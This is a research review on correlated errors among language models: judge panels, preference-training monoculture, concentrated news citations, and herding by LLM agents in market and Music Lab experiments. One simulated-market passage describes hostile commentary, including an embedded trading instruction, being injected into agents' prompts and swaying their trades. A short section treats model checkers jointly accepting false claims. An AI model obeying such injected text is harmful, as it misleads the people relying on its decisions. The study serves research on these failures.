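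Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or used the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. This may be partly because a question can have one plausible wrong option, which two capable models may both choose after ruling out the implausible ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their measure. The explanation makes little difference to someone who relies on a vote, because the models still agree on the wrong answer.

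*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example of the harm shared errors can do. Models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one.

Developers often use a panel of models to grade other models' work. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The judges had to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and 100 people had already labelled each item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges amounted to 2.2 independent votes. On two further sets of items, they amounted to 2.4 and 2.5.

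The panel of nine judges was right on 72% of the items in the main test, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Using models from different companies barely reduced the correlation between the judges' errors. The average correlation was 0.39 for pairs from different families and about 0.44 for pairs from the same family, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

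Guneet Kohli estimates that comparable panels of people would contain between four and six independent opinions. That comparison favours people, because the correct answer was the one most human labellers chose. Some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but ambiguity cannot explain all of them. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models still amounted to only 2.7 independent votes.

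Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, looked at the failure that worries people who use one model to check another, which is that both accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, this happens at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the verdicts of 15 models from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the joint acceptance rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula shows why the effect is small. Two checkers that each accept a quarter of false claims would jointly accept 13.0% of them at a correlation of 0.36 and 11.1% at 0.26. Even with no correlation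 they would accept 6.3%, so a more accurate checker can reduce joint acceptance more than a less correlated one.

Correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often a whole group fails, either. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found that, on open-ended questions in mathematics, coding and science, all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the pairwise correlations implied. On multiple-choice questions, including versions of the same science questions, at least one model was almost always right. Most of the measurements above come from tests with fixed options, so they may understate the risk for agents that write their own answers.

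### Preference training and copies of one model

Agents that run on the same model are even more alike. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) studied them in a prediction market, where traders buy shares that pay out if a particular answer is correct and the price serves as the group's forecast. Ten agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, traded on questions with one true and one false answer. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%, and markets with 40 agents did no better than markets with five.

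These traders could see the market price, so some of their agreement might have come from copying. But when copies of the model answered alone, without seeing a price, the correlation was still 0.59. Across four model families, the average correlation between answers given alone was 0.68 for copies of the same model and 0.40 for different models.

Begin and colleagues trace much of this similarity to preference training, in which people or an automated judge choose between pairs of answers and developers adjust the model to produce the preferred kind. They compared versions of the same model from before and after this training. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion. Another pair of versions showed a larger rise, of 0.46, but that model was close to guessing before training, and Begin and colleagues do not treat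 the result as their main estimate.

Preference training made copies of the larger model more alike, but it also raised their accuracy from 68% to 78%. The questions came from a test of common misconceptions, so the results may overstate how often models share errors on other subjects.

Adding randomness to a model's answers can lower the correlation between its copies without adding any knowledge. The correlation would be 1 if the model always gave the same answer to the same question. When Begin and colleagues raised the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54, but accuracy did not improve.

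All the agents in this market and the models in the comparisons above received the same questions, with no private signals. Deployed agents may have different documents and clients, which should make their errors less alike. The measurements therefore show the effect of a shared model when the evidence is identical, and agents with good private evidence could do better.

### More capable models and a simulated market

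In September 2026, Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, examined whether trading decisions become more alike as models improve. They divided each decision into two parts. The corrective part responds to the gap between a share's price and its true value. The non-corrective part is everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend or to an analyst's opinion. If the non-corrective parts have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average across N agents is

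(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding trading agents shrinks the term divided by N but leaves ρσ² unchanged. Ross and colleagues call ρσ² a risk floor. It corresponds to the upper limit of 1/ρ on the effective number of opinions.

Researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They averaged five answers per model in each scenario, used a regression to remove each model's response to the price gap, and correlated the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. The correlations were stronger for pairs with higher scores on general ability tests. A regression on the pair's average ability and on whether the two models shared a provider explained 48% or 58% of the differences between pairs, depending on the ability score used. Sharing a provider made no significant difference.

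The variance of one model's remainder was 0.021, and the variance for a large group could not fall below 0.010. Nearly half of the variation would therefore remain however many of these models a market had, so the group would reduce variance only about as much as two independent models.

The 21 pairs suggest a link with capability, but the evidence is weaker than that number might imply, because each model appears in six pairs and one unusual model could affect all six. At most a handful of pairs shared a provider, so the study could easily have missed a provider effect. Capable models may also react alike to a trend or an analyst's view because that reaction is sensible, so the non-corrective part is not the same as error. Kim and colleagues' finding about accurate models supports the link more directly, since it concerns answers that were definitely wrong.

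Ross and colleagues then built a market in a single share. The share's true value began at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two thirds. Language-model agents received a noisy signal of this value and traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. In each round the price moved in proportion to the difference between purchases and sales. All the agents in a given market ran on the same model, which was Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

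When the agents had accurate information, their similarity was useful. The price stayed closer to the true value as AI agents replaced more of the random traders. When only AI agents traded, the average gap between the two was about 1.3 with Gemini, 1.7 with Haiku and 2.1 with Sonnet. Sonnet scored highest on general ability but did worst here because it placed smaller orders in response to the same mispricing.

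The researchers next added eight pieces of market commentary to every agent's instructions in each round. When the commentary was mixed and generic, the agents still kept the price close to the true value, and all their orders pushed it towards that value. In the hostile version, all eight pieces claimed that the value signal was 25% to 30% too high. An agent that believed them would treat a share worth 120 as worth 92 to 96, so at a price of 100 it would sell when it should buy. In markets with only AI agents, the gap between price and value grew to five to seven times the gap with random traders alone. Only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's pushed the price towards the true value.

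This is strong evidence that a shared source can turn helpful traders into harmful ones, but weaker evidence that better models are riskier, because the experiment did not include a market of equally capable agents with uncorrelated judgement. That comparison is needed to support the paper's title. The hostile commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower value, so part of the damage may have come from agents obeying it. Agents might more often resist a news report that was merely mistaken.

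### From a few models to millions of users

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Saurabh Kohli (2026) used the effective-number formula to ask how many independent opinions users of AI financial advice might be getting. In September 2026 one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot usage, and the next four had 10.9%, 5.9%, 1.8% and 1.0%. The chance that two randomly chosen users have the same provider is the sum of the squared shares, or 0.66.

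Kohli assumes that 40% of the variation in an agent's views comes from its client's personal circumstances. Two agents with the same provider then have a correlation of 0.6. For agents with different providers, Kohli multiplies this by 0.48, the ratio of the floor to the single-model variance in Ross and colleagues' study, and gets 0.29. The average correlation over all pairs of users is therefore

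0.66 × 0.6 + 0.34 × 0.29 = 0.49,

and 1/0.49 is about 2.0. However many million clients the agents advise, their views vary as much as those of two independent investors. For companies that buy access to models directly, where spending is spread more evenly over providers, the figure is 2.7. If usage were divided among so many providers that two users almost never had the same one, the correlation would still be 0.29, and the effective number would only rise to about 3.5.

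Kohli does not cite a measurement for the 40% assumed in these figures. If personal circumstances made no difference, the effective number would be 1.2 at present and 2.1 with perfect provider diversity. The usage shares cover all chatbot use, and people who want investment advice may choose differently. The shares could also understate concentration, because some competing products run on the same underlying model. The exact value of 2.0 is therefore uncertain, but the ceiling is low mainly because different companies' models are similar, so it is not very sensitive to market shares. The effective number also describes agents' views and not their trades, which respond to other shared rules in Kohli's market model.

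### How few outlets AI search tools cite

Agents that search the web may also end up with the same evidence. Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, compared the news outlets that AI systems cite with those people visit. They measured concentration by summing the squares of the outlets' shares, so a doubling means the effective number of equally sized outlets has halved. In the typical country, citations were more concentrated than visits for all five systems in their main dataset, by factors ranging from 1.23 for Grok to 2.08 for Gemini.

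Different systems also favoured similar outlets, with a typical correlation of 0.65 between two systems' rankings. Carragher and Carley calculate that the correlation would have been about 0.26 if the systems had agreed only because both tended to cite popular outlets. Other features that suit search tools, such as free access, may explain part of the difference. Some extra concentration may also be unavoidable because an AI answer cites only a few sources.

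The language of a question can also lead agents to the same source. When people asked about a country in its own language, state-controlled media made up 16.7% of the citations of that country's outlets, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China accounted for most of the difference.

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed about 366,000 citations from real conversations between March and May 2025, 9% of which were to news outlets. The 20 most-cited outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, 31.9% of those from Google's and 28.5% of those from Perplexity's. The news agencies Reuters and the Associated Press together received 35% of the news citations from OpenAI's models.

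Yang also compared the systems' citation patterns on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. Models from the same provider scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and models from different providers between 0.11 and 0.58. Agents with the same provider are therefore likely to share sources as well as a model, an overlap that Kohli's calculation does not count separately. Agents with different providers have more varied sources. Carragher and Carley could still be right about the rankings, because two systems can rank outlets similarly even if one cites its top-ranked outlets in a much larger share of cases.

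Individual sources overlap even less. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini, which cited 26,266 different sources between them. The sum of the four systems' separate totals is only 998 higher, so fewer than 4% of the sources can have appeared in more than one system's answers. Citations were still spread unequally across websites, with a Gini index of 0.68 (0 means equal shares and 1 means complete concentration).

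However, agents that cite different links may still rely on the same evidence. Newspapers often reprint agency reports, so four agents might cite four newspapers but rely on one reporter. Citation counts can also overstate how much systems rely on the same outlet, because a system may cite an outlet without giving it much weight in the answer. None of these studies measured how often a false report in one outlet changed the answers of several systems at once, which would be the most direct test of whether a shared source makes agents fail together.

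## Sequential decision games played by people and by language models

Laboratory games can test cascade theory more cleanly than market data can, because the experimenter assigns the private signals and can see when a player disregards one. Economists have run such games with people since the 1990s, and researchers have recently run some of them with language models.

### Drawing balls from urns

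Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, implemented the cascade model with two urns. One held two light balls and one dark ball, and the other held two dark and one light. The experimenters picked an urn at random and kept the choice secret. Each participant in turn drew a ball in private, put it back and announced a guess about the urn. Correct guesses earned money. Later participants knew the earlier guesses but not the colours of the earlier balls.

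A drawn ball indicates the correct urn two times in three. If the first two participants guess "light" because they both drew light balls, the odds on the light urn are 4 to 1. A third participant who draws a dark ball should lower the odds to 2 to 1 and still guess "light". Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which it was rational to follow the earlier guesses.

It was less clear why people followed. In many positions, a player who reasons correctly makes the same guess as one who just trusts her own ball. In *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) ran an experiment to distinguish the two, and the rule "follow your own signal" explained people's choices much better than correct reasoning did.

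*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments, with 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants. When players did best by following others against their own signal, they earned 53% of the possible payoff, barely more than they would have earned by guessing at random. Weizsäcker estimates, as quoted in the Overcoming Bias blog post *The Wisdom Of Others*, that the average player abandons her own signal only when the odds that it is wrong exceed 2 to 1, although anything above 1 to 1 should be enough for her to do so. The third participant in the urn game faces odds of at most 2 to 1, which is right at that threshold.

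A comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* by Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) objected that Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the signals from the data, although the players knew the true figures. This can make rational play appear irrational. The size of the players' bias toward their own signals is therefore uncertain, but its direction agrees with Huck and Oechssler's result. The bias also helps later players, as slight overconfidence does in the cascade model.

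Experience may matter too. *Information Cascades* reports an experiment in which professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade judged the quality of public signals better than students did.

### A market game for finance professionals

In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets: An Experiment with Financial Market Professionals*, Cipriani and Guarino (2009) turned the game into a small market. They recruited 32 employees of London financial institutions, who played in groups of eight. The players traded an asset that was equally likely to be worth 0 or 100 and whose price started at 50. In each of eight periods, a computer chose one player, who could buy one unit from a computerized market maker, sell one to it or do nothing. Before deciding, that player saw a signal, white for a high value and blue for a low one, that was right 70% of the time. A buyer earned the asset's value minus the price,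 and a seller earned the price minus the value. The other players saw the trade but not the signal.

Before seeing her signal, each player had to state what she would do if it was white and if it was blue. A player who would buy either way was ignoring her signal. This counted as herding if most earlier trades were purchases, and as "contrarian" behaviour if most were sales. The method separates imitation from agreement between people who happen to have similar information, which is seldom possible with real trades.

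The game has three versions. Cipriani and Guarino used the first two with the professionals, and the third comes from their earlier experiment with students, *Herd Behavior in a Laboratory Financial Market*.

| Version | Price | What a player should do |
|---|---|---|
| Certain event | Moves fully with each trade | Always follow her own signal |
| Uncertain event | Moves only slightly with each trade | Herd once purchases outnumber sales by two, or the reverse |
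| Fixed price | Stays at 50 | Herd once purchases outnumber sales by two, or the reverse |

In the certain-event version, the price rises to 70 after one purchase and to 84 after two, which removes any reason to herd, as in Avery and Zemsky's basic model.

In the uncertain-event version, there is an 85% chance that nothing has happened, in which case the asset is worth 50 and all trades are random. Otherwise the asset is worth 0 or 100, and 95% of traders have a signal. Players with a signal know that something has happened, but the market maker assigns only a 14% chance to any given trade being informed. After two purchases, the market maker has raised the price to about 58, but a player with a blue signal should value the asset at about 69, so she should buy against her signal. After only one purchase she should still sell, because she values the asset at 49 and the price is 54.

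In the certain-event version, the professionals seldom herded, as theory predicts, but some traded against the crowd, contrary to theory. In the uncertain-event version, they herded more often, though less than theory predicts, and the contrarian trades disappeared. In both versions, some players declined to trade, which made prices less informative.

For *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets*, Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider ran a much larger experiment in which more than 6,400 people played a similar game online. A moving price prevented herding, but contrarian trades again appeared and distorted the price, which rarely reached the true value even after 20 decisions.

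### Four language models in the same game

At the US Federal Reserve, Hansen and Lee (2025) replayed the professionals' game with language models for *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Each model played all 32 roles in its own run of the experiment. The models received written instructions based on the originals and, in each period, a record of past trades and of their own earlier decisions and reasons.

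Hansen and Lee report that the models followed their private signals in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version, compared with 46% to 51% for people. Cascades accounted for 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of people's. The fuller results in the 2026 update (Hansen and Lee, 2026) show that the 20% figure for people holds only in the certain-event version.

| Planned decision | People, certain event | Models, certain event | People, uncertain event | Models, uncertain event | Models, fixed price |
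|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal, whichever colour | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| Follow one colour, no trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| Same trade on both colours | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% | 0% |
| No trade on either colour | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Trade against both colours | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |

All the models' cascades were contrarian, meaning that when the models did trade against their own signals, they also traded against the crowd. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles caused by herding.

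The models behind these averages differed widely. In the certain-event version, Llama 3 followed its signal in 98% of decisions and Claude 3.7 in 71%, but Nova Pro and Claude 3.5 did so in only 38% and 37%, less often than people. The 2026 update uses the same four models, all released before March 2025, so it does not show how current models would play.

### Why the models did not herd

The models' explanations suggest that they seldom herded because they paid little attention to what others had done. In most explanations, the models valued the asset from the signal alone, at 70 after a white signal and 30 after a blue one, and compared that value with the price. Only 17% of the explanations in the certain-event version mentioned the market trend or past trades, and fewer than 10% did in the uncertain-event version. The models' stated reasons may not be their real ones, although they are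 consistent with the models' choices here.

This simple rule can account for most of the results. At a price of 50, an agent that uses it buys on white and sells on blue. After one purchase in the certain-event version, the price is 70, so the agent sees no profit in buying on white and may decline to trade. After two purchases, the price is 84, which is above both of the agent's estimates, so it sells whatever its signal. The rule produces the contrarian trades and the many cases in which a model followed one colour and did nothing on the other. In one session, the price had fallen to 15.52, and an agent planned to buy even on a blue signal because it valued the asset at 30. If it had counted the evidence in the price, its estimate would have been about 7.

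The same rule explains why the models looked much more rational in the other versions. With an uncertain event, purchases must outnumber sales by six before the price passes 70, and a fixed price never does. An agent that ignores everyone else will therefore follow its signal almost every time in these versions. Hansen and Lee call this behaviour "rational", but herding would have been more profitable in 37% of the models' decisions with an uncertain event and 38% with a fixed price. The models never herded in those cases. People also failed to herd in most of the cases where it would have been more profitable for them, which fits the pooled results from the urn games.

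Unlike the other models, Llama 3 rarely calculated a value from the signal alone, and it mentioned the trend or past trades more often. It reasoned loosely that a white signal made a high value more likely, and so came closest to the right strategy in the certain-event version.

Changing the models' incentives or roles did not produce much herding. Hansen and Lee made the game's currency worthless, then worth a million pounds a unit, and told the agents to act as professional traders or as people driven partly by greed and fear. Extending the uncertain-event version from 8 to 20 periods did not produce much herding either.

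### Telling the models when herding pays

An investment firm would probably tune its agents to earn more, so Hansen and Lee also told the models when theory favoured following the herd. In the uncertain-event version, the models then made the same trade on both colours in 59% of decisions, compared with none before. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 herded in 75% of decisions and Claude 3.7 in 40%. Nova Pro never herded, but it usually declined to trade on a signal that contradicted the advice. With a fixed price, the models took most of the opportunities to herd, but also herded in 4% of decisions where it was unprofitable.

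The estimated average profit in the uncertain-event version rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. That gain may be too high, because the formula behind both the advice and the estimate counts every earlier purchase as evidence, even purchases by agents following the same advice. Eyster and Rabin's naive agents make the same mistake. For three of the models, the researchers also counted herding as profitable in every period after the first. Under the game's rules, a single earlier purchase does not justify herding, so some of the advice may have been wrong.

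The experiment still shows that one sentence in a model's instructions can remove its reluctance to herd. Hansen and Lee used their results to simulate longer markets of 100 periods. With the advised agents and an uncertain event, herding made the typical market more accurate but a few markets almost completely wrong. At least three quarters of the markets ended within 0.13 of the asset's true value, but the worst ended 99.99 away because the agents had herded on wrong signals.

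### When red means good news

Hansen and Lee also changed the colours of the signals. The results barely changed when green meant a high value and red a low one. When red meant a high value and green a low one, the share of decisions that followed the signal fell from 99% to 51% with an uncertain event and from nearly 100% to 23% with a fixed price.

Much of the error came from Claude 3.5, which made the wrong trade on both colours in every decision. This alone accounts for the 25% error rate in the four-model average. Llama 3 identified green as the bad signal but sometimes gave reasons to buy on it anyway, and in some cases it followed the crowd. Nova Pro performed fairly well and Claude 3.7 was unaffected, so the weakness may diminish as models improve.

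Hansen and Lee take the result as evidence that models have absorbed human associations. The result is also a clear case of model monoculture, because all the agents running on Claude 3.5 made the same mistake.

### How models weigh advisers against their own evidence

Zhong and colleagues (2025) measured deference more directly in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*. They gave nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a choice between two equally likely answers. Each model received one piece of private evidence and the decisions of one to three advisers, described as either people or AI systems. The instructions stated how accurate the evidence and the advisers were.

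The researchers estimated a weight for each source from the models' answers. A weight of 1 means the model used the source exactly as its stated accuracy warrants. A source with accuracy q and weight w shifts the odds by a factor of (q / (1 − q))^w. An adviser who is right 55% of the time and has a weight of 1.55 therefore counts as much as one who is right about 58% of the time. The last column of the table gives this implied accuracy for each scenario.

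| Scenario | Stated accuracy | Weight on own evidence | Weight on an adviser | Implied accuracy of an adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal case | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 58% |
| Medical diagnosis | 67% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 65% |

The models gave human and AI advisers almost equal weight. When a single adviser contradicted a model's private evidence, the two should have cancelled out, but the models followed their private evidence in 61% of investment trials, 54% of medical trials and 40% of legal trials. In a sequence of legal decisions, models like these would often follow the first decision they saw, whereas the average person in the urn games would need stronger evidence to follow others.

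Zhong and colleagues conclude that high uncertainty makes models rely more on the crowd, much as people do under social pressure. The experiment cannot establish this, because each level of accuracy appeared in only one scenario. The models may instead defer more to lawyers than to investment analysts. The implied accuracies also suggest that part of the effect may have arisen because the models treated every adviser as right roughly 60% of the time and paid too little attention to the stated accuracy. That would not explain why, in the legal case, they trusted an adviser more than their own equally accurate evidence.

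These results seem to conflict with those from the market game, where models mostly ignored other traders. Claude 3.7 took part in both studies, so the choice of models does not fully explain the difference. The form of the information is a likelier reason. Zhong and colleagues gave the models each adviser's verdict and its accuracy, which they could use directly. In the market game, the models had to infer earlier traders' signals from a list of trades, and most did not try.

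### Stated odds and independent signals

Deployed agents usually see information closer to an adviser's verdict than to a bare list of trades. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* describes agents that assess applications in turn and read their predecessors' judgements. Small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none. Some of that agreement probably arose because the agents shared a model, not because they copied each other. But popularity counts can also sway models. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) found that most of the models they tested herded more than people did. The low herding rates in the market game therefore poorly predict how agents will behave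 when they can see ratings or recommendations.

Players in these games also know every probability, for example that their own signal is right exactly 70% of the time. An agent reading a company's accounts has no such figure and must judge how reliable it and others are. The games are also too short to show what happens after hundreds of decisions.

The models' training data may also have included these games, since both the theory and the human experiments are widely published. Hansen and Lee's instructions even named the London laboratory that ran the original experiment. Memory of the theory cannot explain the models' failure to herd, because according to the theory, players should herd in two of the three versions. It could still have helped the models in other ways, and their trouble with reversed colours suggests that some of their success depended on familiar wording.

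The games give every player an independent signal, so they omit the case that matters most for correlated deference, in which players share one. Suppose eight traders in the certain-event version all take their signal from the same model's reading of the same document. If the signal is white and each trader follows it, as theory recommends, the price rises from 50 to 99.9 without anyone herding by the game's definition. The market maker treats the eight purchases as separate pieces of evidence, but they all rest on one signal that is wrong 30% of the time.

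Hansen and Lee set this problem aside, though they note that markets could become more correlated if traders use AI to interpret the news. Lee returned to it with Sriram Nagaraj in a theoretical paper, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). The paper derives a risk floor like the one that Ross and colleagues described, and shows that agents' deference to each other raises it. If agents defer more when markets are under stress, their actions can become correlated even without a common shock. The paper's numbers are illustrative, so it does not establish how large these effects would be in a real market.

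## Experiments with visible popularity and peer answers

In the urn and market games, players know exactly how reliable their own signals are. But someone choosing a song, or an agent choosing a supplier from a list, often has only a vague sense of which option is better and a count of how many others picked each. In experiments with such choices, language models follow the crowd far more readily than they did in the market game.

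### The Music Lab

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built an online music market to study why hit songs are so hard to predict. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, who could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, so their downloads show how appealing each song was without influence from others. The rest entered one of eight parallel "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads.

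In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, participants who could see the counts got a single list with the most downloaded song at the top. In both experiments, visible counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less so, and different songs succeeded in different worlds. Both effects were stronger with the ranked list. The most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

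### Self-correction among people

These results suggest that a lucky start can decide which song succeeds. But van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argued that such luck usually wears off. A worse option A keeps its lead over a better option B only if

P(next person chooses A) ≥ A's share of past choices.

Suppose only 15% of people would choose A without knowing others' choices, but by accident 95% of the first group chose it. If the next group gives equal weight to its own taste and to A's popularity, 55% of it chooses A. When the two groups are the same size, A's overall share drops to 75%, so only 45% of the third group chooses it. The share keeps falling towards 15% because later groups copy the crowd too weakly to maintain A's lead.

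Van de Rijt split the downloads in each Music Lab world into an earlier and a later half, and compared each half with the songs' ranking among people who saw no counts. The later half matched that ranking better in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the grid experiment, the average correlation for the later half was 0.78, close to the 0.79 expected if nobody had seen the counts. In the ranked-list experiment, it was 0.66, below the expected 0.75, so the correction toward that ranking was still incomplete when the experiment ended.

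In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts ran a harsher test with 12,207 participants. They swapped the songs' download counts to reverse the popularity ranking, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Van de Rijt reanalysed the 20 pairs of songs in which the swap had favoured the less appealing song, and found that this song's advantage shrank in every pair. Among the later half of participants, even the most popular song, which the swap had moved to the bottom of the list, had more downloads than its falsely promoted rival, by 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

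Van de Rijt also ran a longer experiment with seven choices between two options, on subjects from wallpaper to a visual puzzle. The better option, meaning the one more people choose when they decide alone, eventually led in every trial. Self-correction therefore returns a group to its independent judgement, which may be wrong.

### The Music Lab with language models

In October 2026, Hashemi and colleagues repeated the Music Lab with 168,480 agents running on 13 models. They used AI to generate 48 new songs, which reduced the risk that a model already knew them. The agents received titles and lyrics but no audio. Each agent had an assigned age, gender, country and two favourite genres. It picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song to others. Agents acted one at a time and exchanged no messages.

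For each model, the researchers created 17 worlds. In one, 1,440 agents saw no recommendation counts. In eight worlds of 720 agents, each title appeared with its number of recommendations so far, and the titles were in random order. In another eight worlds of 720 agents, the counts also appeared, but the titles were in order of popularity.

The two main measures use market shares. A song's share p_w(i) is the fraction of all recommendations in world w that went to song i. Divergence measures how far the shares in a world with counts differ from the shares p_ind(i) in the independent world:

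D_w = Σ p_w(i) × log[p_w(i) / p_ind(i)], summed over the 48 songs.

Divergence is zero when the shares are identical, and it grows as recommendations concentrate on songs that agents seldom recommend when they decide alone. If two songs would each get half the recommendations without counts, a world where one gets 90% has a divergence of 0.37, using natural logarithms. The researchers added half a recommendation to every song's total to avoid dividing by zero.

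Unpredictability measures how much the eight worlds in one condition differ from each other. For each song, the researchers averaged the difference in market share over all 28 pairs of worlds, then averaged the results over the songs:

U = (1/48) × Σ [average of |p_j(i) − p_k(i)| over all pairs of worlds j and k].

In the ranked worlds, U averaged 0.024 across the 13 models, compared with 0.003 when agents saw no counts. These numbers look small because each is an average over 48 songs. Multiplying U by 24 gives the fraction of recommendations that would have to move to other songs for two worlds to match. That fraction was about 57% in the ranked worlds and 7% without counts.

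Hashemi and colleagues applied the same measures to the original Music Lab data. The models' average divergence was about nine times the human level when songs were shown with counts in random order, and about four times when songs were ranked. The gap was smaller with ranking because ranking affected people more than it affected the models. People also favoured songs near the top of a randomly ordered list, which most of the models did not. Some of the human divergence in the ranked worlds may therefore have come from the songs' positions rather than their popularity. If so, the fourfold figure understates the difference in herding.

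### Reasoning models and the first 30 agents

Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, were less susceptible. The other models diverged 2.4 times as far as the reasoning models when counts were shown in random order and 3.2 times as far when songs were ranked. In the ranked worlds, GPT-5 came close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, diverged more than eight times as far as GPT-5. Three reasoning models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were also slightly more predictable than people in the ranked worlds.

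Models that scored higher on a general index of ability also diverged less. The rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 with ranking and −0.55 without it, though the second figure narrowly missed statistical significance. The reasoning models averaged 32 on the index and the others 11, so with only 13 models, the effect of reasoning is hard to separate from that of general ability.

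Early agents had a large influence on later ones. For each world, the researchers compared the songs' market shares among the first 30 agents with their shares among all later agents. They also compared the final shares with those in the independent world. The table gives the correlations.

| Population | Counts in random order: independent appeal | Counts in random order: first 30 | Ranked list: independent appeal | Ranked list: first 30 |
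|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

The first 30 agents made up 4% of each world and could give at most 120 recommendations. Their recommendations predicted later popularity better than independent appeal did for 12 of the 13 models when counts were shown in random order, and for all 13 with ranking. Influence may explain this, but copies of one model also have similar tastes, so early and later agents would partly agree even if they never saw a count. Similar tastes could explain much of the result for GPT-5, whose choices stayed close to its independent ones, but they cannot explain the result for Gemma 3 4B in the ranked worlds, where later popularity had a correlation of 0.998 with the first 30 agents' recommendations and only 0.12 with independent appeal.

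The models' cascades did not reliably correct themselves either. Hashemi and colleagues used van de Rijt's method of comparing the earlier and later halves. Some worlds moved towards the independent ranking and others away from it, and the average change in the ranked worlds was close to zero. Reasoning models strayed less to begin with, but this did not guarantee recovery. Correction may need more than 720 agents.

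### Limits of the comparison with people

No one has run this version of the experiment with people, so some of the difference between people and models may come from differences in experimental design. The original participants listened to music and chose what to download for themselves. The agents read lyrics and chose what to recommend to others, which makes popularity more relevant to their choice. The agents also had to assess exactly four songs, while the original participants could sample as many as they liked.

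The songs have no correct ranking and the agents were not rewarded for choosing well, so divergence shows that a group departed from its independent judgement, not that it made a mistake. When the agents picked four titles to assess, they knew little about the songs except their popularity, so using the counts was reasonable. In a further test with ranked lists, agents could read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four. Average divergence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, though the differences between models remained. All the agents in each world ran on the same model, so the experiment does not show whether groups that mix models would be more stable.

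### Confidence and the form of peer answers

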